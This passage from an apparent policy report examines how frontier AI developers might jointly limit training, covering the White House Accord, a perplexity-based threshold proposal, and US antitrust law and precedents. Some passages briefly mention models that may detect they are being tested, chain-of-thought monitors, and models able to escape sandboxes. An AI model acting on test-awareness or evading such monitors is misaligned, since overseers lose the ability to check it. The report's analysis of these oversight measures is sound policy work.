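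Soon afterwards it became known that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing an industry standards body. Business Today reports that Altman told employees they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. He had little choice, since President Trump was calling the safety concerns a hoax. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver of antitrust law, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three companies could work together on safety without one.

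The talks had evidently not produced common standards by 30 November, when OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By then, an agreement with the president included part of the plan.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk.

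The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
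- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also promise to meet and establish standards and best practices for safety. They add that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The outside audit improves on the 2023 commitments, and a board committee that receives bad news in writing will find it harder to ignore. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have not agreed on a common testing method. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

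The text also starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which favours separate action over coordination. A developer could honour all four layers and still release models as fast as it liked, as long as its controls worked. The only provision that could lead to pacing is the promise to meet and set standards, which allows the companies to agree on limits but doesn't require it. Altman used that provision in November, when he argued that discussing Pachocki's proposal could further the accord's aims.

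### Pachocki's shared limits

Pachocki wrote in a September essay published by OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he also wanted broader intervention. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed a way for developers to decide together when to stop, based on a number that every developer of language models already tracks.

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its average error over a text of N tokens is

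L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call L the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity itself is e to the power L. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent, L would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction.

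The scores in the table come from OpenAI's main evaluation set. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes this set as data from the company's internal code, kept out of training. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

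| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Model or ability at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.819 | 44 percent | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 0.76 | 47 percent | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 percent | Further abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot name |

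The bottom row is the reason for the proposal. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki argues that deep learning research could change as suddenly as mathematics did. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, faster than AI can help people monitor them.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a proposal for developers to agree on norms for testing models that may detect that they are being tested, and for challenging a model's safety case (the argument that it is safe) before first using the model. Developers would then set a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to train past it until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning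 for signs of bad intentions. Once developers had passed the first limit, they would set another.

A shared limit affects the leader differently than a coordinated pause does. Suppose the leading company in the standard example reaches the limit and the milestone takes four months. Its American rival reaches the limit two months later and also waits. The leader loses its lead over that rival, but no company in the agreement can overtake it on this measure. The national lead falls to five months, as it would in a pause. Firms that pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model follow the same pattern.

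A company in second place should therefore prefer a limit to a simultaneous pause, while the leader should prefer the pause. When Pachocki made his proposal, OpenAI was second to Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index. It is unknown whether OpenAI was also second in pretraining, because Anthropic had not published its perplexity scores. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would reveal its position to competitors.

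### Whether perplexity can carry a limit

Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can measure it during training, before anyone knows what the new model can do. It also captures improvements from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, called it a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing schemes.

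But a limit on perplexity would be easy to get around. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress between them came from the later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, which is presumably why he wants other measurements too.

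Comparing companies is harder still, because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. A model that uses longer tokens must predict more text at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, could give a figure comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set. He suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a developer divides it.

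A limit would also reverse companies' usual incentive to inflate their scores. A company that wanted to keep training would have a reason to get a lower score, for example by choosing test data unlike anything its model had seen, so an outside evaluator would have to hold the test set and run the measurement.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, and that researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that a low score proves a model is accurate. Parekh's (2026) *‘All Together Now’ in AI* explains that in September Amodei instead proposed checkpoints based on what a model can do. Under his proposal, a model able to escape from common sandboxes (closed test environments) would need certified alignment before release. He thought that limits on ingredients such as computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research,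 would be easier to game. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which it adopted later, is a limit of that kind. thezvi complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete metric.

### Altman and Brockman's post

On 30 November Altman and Brockman included Pachocki's idea in a broader statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that competition drives progress and prevents concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they say people's control over their own future also matters. They therefore want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

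They think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so better alignment alone would not justify removing the limit. Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety and people's abilities grew. He called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

The details would have to include a way of comparing AI with people. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, but a score for predicting code does not show how far a model is above or below human ability. The proposed criteria for the first threshold concern monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Monitorability is a more practical starting point, and the one Pachocki chose.

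They also write that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost", which fits its fall in the autumn rankings.

### Who stayed out, and why

Huang spoke against a slowdown two days before Amodei published his September essay, according to Parekh, who agrees with him. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier developer, so it would lose sales if they trained less. Huang nevertheless signed the accord, whose terms include audits but not restraint.

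Meta's position is similar. Zuckerberg, who trusts customers to punish careless developers, welcomed the accord as a "significant positive step". Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so opinion inside the company is divided.

Microsoft did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Amodei's call and the company published a perplexity score within days of OpenAI doing so. Its score in November matched that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late July. On that measure, Microsoft was perhaps four months behind OpenAI. If the six signatories stopped together and Microsoft carried on, their lead would be those four months rather than the nine months of the national lead.

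Anthropic supports pacing but, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, had not published perplexity scores, possibly because of its stock market listing. thezvi explains that the company is in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December, and that investors could ask why a figure published now was missing from its prospectus. Nathan Calvin argues that the figure cannot be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI released its own.

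### The schemes against the four conditions

| Scheme | Every developer near the frontier | The act held back | Showing compliance | Cost of defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Most American developers, but not xAI | None | Companies' own disclosures | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The main American developers and a few Chinese ones | Developing or deploying a model above the company's own risk threshold | Published frameworks, with no common check | Bad publicity |
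| Frontier Model Forum | Six members, without xAI, as of 2024 | None | Members exchange warnings | None for going faster |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | Employees, not companies | None | Requests tools for it | None |
| Planned standards body, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies, without Microsoft | None | Each company's own outside auditor | Bad publicity and the president's displeasure |
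| Coordinated pausing, by agreement | Whoever signs | Related research after any member fails a test | Own tests, or a shared auditor | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Pachocki's limits | No developer had committed itself | Training past a score not yet chosen | Published scores, hard to compare | None proposed |
| Altman and Brockman's post | Addressed to every developer | Passing thresholds without safeguards | Developers demonstrate safeguards | None proposed |

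The two most specific proposals have no members, and the agreements that companies have signed either include no commitment to hold anything back or leave that decision to each company. If the companies are in an assurance game, where each would cooperate if it expected the others to, Microsoft's and OpenAI's published scores are more useful than another joint declaration. If any large developer would rather cheat, the others need a way to penalize cheating.

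Developers could agree by contract to penalties for breaking a voluntary commitment, if antitrust law allowed it. For example, each member could deposit money that it would forfeit if it trained past an agreed limit. Investors can already sue listed companies over misleading statements, but this also encourages those companies to promise less. Anthropic's prospectus contains a warning that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

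## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

If developers signed a contract to forfeit money for training past an agreed limit, they would have less reason to cheat, but the contract would also give any plaintiff written proof that competitors had agreed to hold back their products. American courts are very suspicious of such agreements, so the legality of a joint slowdown depends on exactly what the companies promise one another.

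### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can bring civil cases and, for the worst conduct, criminal ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same agreements under its own statute, and state attorneys general and injured customers can sue. Customers who win collect three times their loss, and each company in the agreement is liable for the full amount.

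Section 1 covers only agreements. A company that delays its own model without promising anything to a rival, as Anthropic says it did in November, does not violate it.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without hearing the companies' reasons, and lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. They include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output (make or sell less). In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid higher fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held that a worthy aim did not excuse the boycott.

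Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can then try to show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

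A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be lawful if a genuine collaboration needs it. Courts call this an ancillary restraint, and they call a restriction that no genuine collaboration needs "naked". Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of chemical companies that swap products so that each can supply customers the other would have served. Similarly, two AI developers that test each other's unreleased models could promise not to train on what they see, because neither would open its model without that promise. A court would probably treat an added promise to stop training for six months as naked, because the developers could test each other's models without it.

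The Supreme Court sometimes applies the rule of reason even to a restriction on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids, but it considered the college sports association's reasons for limiting televised football because teams have to agree on some rules to play at all. The association still lost. AI developers would find it hard to claim the same exception, since each can build a model without the others.

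### The engineers who feared competition

The usual argument for letting AI developers coordinate is that competition causes a race to the bottom on safety. The Supreme Court rejected an argument of the same form in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and that people would die in badly designed buildings and bridges.

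The Court did not decide whether this was true, because it held that it did not matter. In passing the Sherman Act, Congress had assumed that competition produces better goods and services, and companies cannot defend an agreement by disputing that assumption in court. The justices called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Any such exception would have to come from Congress.

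The decision matters for AI because the Court applied the rule of reason. Even if an agreement between developers were not automatically illegal, they would still have to show that it helped competition, and lowering the risk of catastrophe does not obviously count as helping competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any sale. But he thinks judges are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous in one industry.

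Engineers could still agree on some ethical rules, such as a ban on deceptive bids, because the Court accepted that such rules may promote competition. AI developers can make a similar case for safety measures that help customers, such as tests that let a hospital compare two models before buying one. That case is harder to make for measures that protect outsiders, such as the victims of a criminal who uses a model for hacking. Customers' choices protect outsiders least, so developers most need to coordinate on the measures that are hardest to defend legally.

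### Four agreements, from the safest to the riskiest

Sharing data about vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn one another of flaws and threats. A plaintiff would argue that companies also learn from these warnings what a rival's unreleased model can do and when it will go on sale, which helps them avoid competing hard. The companies would answer that they exchange technical facts, as banks do about computer viruses, and that each still decides alone what to build and sell. They should win if they keep release dates and business plans out of the exchange. Warning that a model has a dangerous new ability is riskier than warning about a flaw, because competitors can learn from it how far ahead the developer is.

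In April 2026, Semafor asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies copying their models. He declined to comment on that case but said that his division monitored such cooperation (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). This kind of cooperation protects the national lead without using any of it for safety.

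Common tests are somewhat riskier. A plaintiff would say that the largest developers had designed tests that suited their own models and that newcomers could not afford. The plaintiff could cite *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), in which makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability. Developers would reply that their tests give customers information, that any company can use them, and that nobody has to pass one before selling a model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

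A common release threshold is a promise not to sell a model until it passes an agreed test. A plaintiff would call this an agreement to keep products off the market and argue that the delay harms customers whatever its purpose. The defendants would call it a quality standard, like those for electrical goods, which any company can meet once its product is good enough. Much depends on whether the developers promise one another to comply. The companies have a reasonable case if an independent body publishes the threshold and each developer decides for itself whether to follow it. If they sign an agreement with penalties, a court may treat it simply as competitors delaying one another's products.

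Alaga and Schuett's proposal for a single auditor falls between these two versions. Each developer would sign a contract with the auditor but not with its rivals. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

A joint limit on training is the riskiest of the four, and Pachocki's shared limit on perplexity would be one if developers promised each other to observe it. A plaintiff would argue that the companies that make the best models agreed not to make better ones. Such an agreement restricts output, or at least innovation, and the 1978 decision rules out safety as a defence.

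The defendants could argue that courts use the automatic rule only for kinds of agreement they know well, and that none has ruled on a joint pause in dangerous research. A court might therefore judge the pause under the rule of reason, which would require the companies to show a benefit to competition. They could then argue that the limit is ancillary to a joint research programme, such as one to develop the better monitoring that Pachocki wants before developers go further. Holland & Knight note that a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. But the limit would have to be necessary for the research, and companies can study monitoring while they train. The argument would be strong only if the research depended on the limit, for example because the companies had pooled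 the computing power they would otherwise have used for training.

Making a training limit more credible also strengthens an antitrust plaintiff's case. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies cheat unless something stops them, so the only useful agreements are the ones most exposed to a lawsuit. In an assurance game, companies may not need to promise anything. Each can publish its own limit, watch the others, and keep to it only while the others hold back too. Courts do not treat such parallel behaviour by itself as an agreement, though a plaintiff would look for evidence that the companies had arranged it.

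### Existing protections and their gaps

Congress has protected some joint research by competitors since 1984. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government of the venture pay only actual damages, not triple damages, if they lose. Joint testing and research on alignment could qualify. But Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most promises by partners to limit their research outside the venture, and a joint training limit would be such a promise. A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to organisations that set standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

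A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A letter would help developers planning common tests, but it would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing, and the department could change its mind.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to have antitrust trouble if they exchanged technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack or the defences against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports of AI incidents and weaknesses, but notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace, output or release dates. Congress went further in the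 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead thinks some research on AI safety might fit the act's wording, though he would rather Congress said so. Congress gave the act an expiry date, so companies could not rely on it indefinitely.

The two agencies have had no broader guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew their 2000 guidelines as outdated. Those guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and several replies asked for protection for safety work by AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on an update.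 They had apparently not issued one by early December.

Even good guidance would only tell companies how officials intend to use their own powers. Judges in private cases may find it persuasive but need not follow it. According to the article on Mondaq, agencies can interpret an exemption that Congress has passed but cannot create one. The officials in charge also change. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the antitrust division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

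A president's approval does not exempt competitors from antitrust law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up prices pointed out that federal officials had known of and encouraged their programme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet and establish safety standards, but Trump's signature on it would not protect them if those standards included a joint limit on training. Some statutes do let officials grant protection. The Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, shields certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government.

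Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by lobbying the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore campaign together for a limit that they might not lawfully agree on between themselves.

### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help developers coordinate, and that the government would at least need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he compared this with the airline industry,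 where companies help one another with safety.

Amodei and OpenAI may not disagree much about the law. Lehane is right if he means incident reports and common tests, which airlines also share. But airlines do not agree to fly fewer planes until flying is safer. Amodei also wanted limits on the growth of capabilities, and the kind of waiver he described would not be enough for those, because it would protect the companies' discussions but not any agreement they reached.

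On 15 September, Ferguson said he would be deeply sceptical of requests for an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies would use the two together to keep newcomers out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both at once.

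His suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption would let the present leaders decide together how fast anyone at the frontier may go. But regulation need not burden newcomers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Its summary of the bill mentions no antitrust exemption.

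Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, though nobody had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request is larger than Amodei's and closer to what a slowdown would need.

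Two officials who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. Both arguments are sound but limited. A developer can test its own model thoroughly without consulting anyone, but neither argument removes the risk that it will then lose first place to one that doesn't. Existing law on defective products also mostly applies after the harm is done.

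*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Critics are right that a joint slowdown is legally a cartel, since competitors who agree to produce less are a cartel whatever their motives. The law also prohibits agreements to do less on safety, as carmakers learned after agreeing to hold back cleaner engines, so it protects competition on safety as well as on speed.

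On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of unnamed independent antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Nearly all opposed an exemption written by Congress, and several wanted business review letters or other guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another thought that the Supreme Court's 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all, and feared that doing so would lead them to weigh other social aims too. If that reading of the decision is right, agency guidance could not authorise such balancing.

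Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. The exemption had not become law when a group of customers sued the companies on 18 September.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse the four companies of violating Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which they say would give paying subscribers less for their money. They propose to represent other paying subscribers across the country, and want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

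According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew of the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows OpenAI went ahead anyway.

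The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and under the 1978 decision they don't need to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

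The hardest part of the plaintiffs' case is proving an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required a complaint to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, because competitors often behave alike without one. Supporting pacing in general, with no date, limit or duration, commits a company to little. The plaintiffs' best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain proposed common terms to several film distributors in a letter that named them all as recipients. The Court held that the distributors had joined an unlawful scheme by going along with the proposal, although nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other. But those distributors changed their terms, whereas Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models that autumn.

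The events of 30 November may help the plaintiffs more, because that day Anthropic published an essay on its training delay and OpenAI called for a common commitment. Anthropic's natural defence would be that it had decided on the delay independently and disclosed it in October.

The plaintiffs would also have to show how much the slowdown cost them. If a court found that it had made Anthropic's products worth 5 percent less to all its customers for three months, their loss would be about $850 million based on third-quarter revenue, or $2.5 billion after tripling. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, but the other companies' customers could claim damages too, the total would grow with each further quarter, and any one company could be liable for all of it. A general counsel would reasonably advise against signing an agreement that carried that risk.

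By early December the case had not reached these questions, and the court had apparently not yet decided whether the complaint describes a valid claim. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, a private procedure that usually keeps customers from suing as a group. The plaintiffs objected in late October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

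The companies meanwhile face the opposite demand in another court. On 12 November nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). A court order to stop would solve the antitrust problem, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy among competitors.

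### Which kinds of slowing need an exemption

The legal risk rises with the amount of the national lead that an agreement could free. The table applies this to the standard example.

| Way of slowing down | Time it could free | Exemption needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | About two months | No, because there is no agreement |
| Developers share flaws and use common tests | None directly | No, though guidance would reassure them |
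| Each developer sets its own limit and watches its rivals | Up to nine months if all hold back | No, if each really decides alone |
| An independent body sets a release threshold and each developer decides whether to follow it | As long as the threshold delays releases | Probably not, but a business review letter would help |
| Developers promise one another to observe a release threshold | As long as the threshold delays releases | Probably, if the promise is binding |
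| Developers promise one another to limit training | Up to nine months if all American developers ahead of China join | Yes |
| Congress limits training | Up to nine months | No, because companies would be obeying a law |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems right for everything down to the independent threshold. Developers who say that antitrust law prevents them from sharing incidents or agreeing on tests are either badly advised or looking for an excuse, and they can find out whether it does by accepting Woodward's offer to meet.

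Neither guidance nor a letter from the Justice Department could protect a binding agreement to slow training from lawsuits by customers and state attorneys general, so only Congress could make one legally safe. Felstead proposes amending the 1984 research act to permit restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The exemption would take effect when a specific safety trigger occurred, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. These conditions would answer part of Ferguson's objection, since a company could not use a temporary limit tied to a test result to protect its position for years. Congress could also require the companies to admit new members on equal terms and bar them from discussing prices.

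An exemption would allow companies to agree to limit training but would not require them to, so a developer that stayed out could still overtake the group. A legal limit on training would bind that developer too, but both measures need an act of Congress. The main advantages of an exemption are therefore speed and flexibility. Congress might agree to let companies choose a limit sooner than it could agree on one itself, and the companies could revise their limit as models changed.

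## Earlier cases of rivals coordinating, with and without official approval

American competitors have often coordinated with the government's approval, and sometimes without it. Officials who approved nearly always wanted the industry to produce more. AI developers who agreed to slow training would produce less, or later, so the closest precedents are the few cases in which rivals limited or delayed what they produced.

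| Case | Who coordinated | Legal footing | Who supervised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patent pool, 1917–1975 | American aircraft makers | Patent licences that the Attorney General had called lawful | The makers' own association | More aircraft |
| Industry codes, 1933–1935 | Firms in more than 500 industries | Exemption in the National Industrial Recovery Act | National Recovery Administration | Higher prices and wages, often through lower output |
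| Voluntary agreements, since 1950 | Oil, medical supply and nuclear-fuel companies, among others | Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A sponsoring agency, with the Justice Department and the FTC | More supply |
| SEMATECH, from 1987 | 14 American chipmakers | The 1984 act on joint research | The Pentagon's research agency | Better chip manufacturing |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since 1979 | All operators of American nuclear plants | Private association | Its own inspectors, with a federal regulator behind them | Safer plants |
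| Responsible Care, since 1988 | American chemical companies | Rules of a trade association | At first, nobody outside the industry | Less pollution and fewer accidents |
| Smog devices, 1953–1969 | Four American carmakers | None | Nobody | Holding back pollution controls |
| Diesel exhaust, 2009–2014 | Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group | None | Nobody | Holding back cleaner exhausts |

### Patents and chips

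In early 1917 an American company could hardly build a modern aircraft without risking a lawsuit over patents, most of which belonged to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. The United States entered the First World War that April. A government advisory committee urged the manufacturers to settle, and in July they formed an association whose members licensed their patents to one another for a flat fee, at first $200 an aircraft. American factories built about 14,000 aircraft in 1918, up from about 2,000 the year before. Most of the increase came from military orders, but the licences let any member take those orders without fear of an injunction.

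The Attorney General's opinion of 1917 did not protect the association permanently. In 1972 the Justice Department sued it, arguing that companies had little reason to out-invent their rivals if they had to share the results with them. A consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enforces, dissolved the association in 1975.

SEMATECH began in 1987, when American chipmakers were losing customers to Japanese ones. Its members, including Intel and IBM, worked together on manufacturing methods and tools, but each still designed and sold its own chips. The Pentagon paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the cost. American chipmakers recovered afterward, though economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because sharing research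 reduced duplication.

AI developers could copy this arrangement with a joint laboratory for monitoring and alignment, and the 1984 act would probably cover it. However, SEMATECH did not slow any company down, and its members cut their own chip research. If the laboratory's members likewise cut their own safety research, total spending on safety research would grow by less than the laboratory's budget.

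### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Section 708 lets the president approve agreements between competitors after finding that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that a government sponsor must call or approve each meeting at which the companies make decisions, and that the companies must keep records and show them to the Justice Department and the FTC on request.

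An agreement takes effect only if the Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. The Attorney General must then report every year on the agreement to Congress and the president.

Companies that acted at the president's request were originally immune from antitrust law, but in 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that a company must prove in court. The company has to show that it obeyed the act, kept to the terms of the agreement and was not trying to violate antitrust law. The defence works against prosecutors, states and customers, so it protects a company much better than a business review letter does. It probably does not cover claims under state consumer-protection laws, which subscribers unhappy with a slowdown could try. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor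 Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that no court has published a decision on the limits of the defence.

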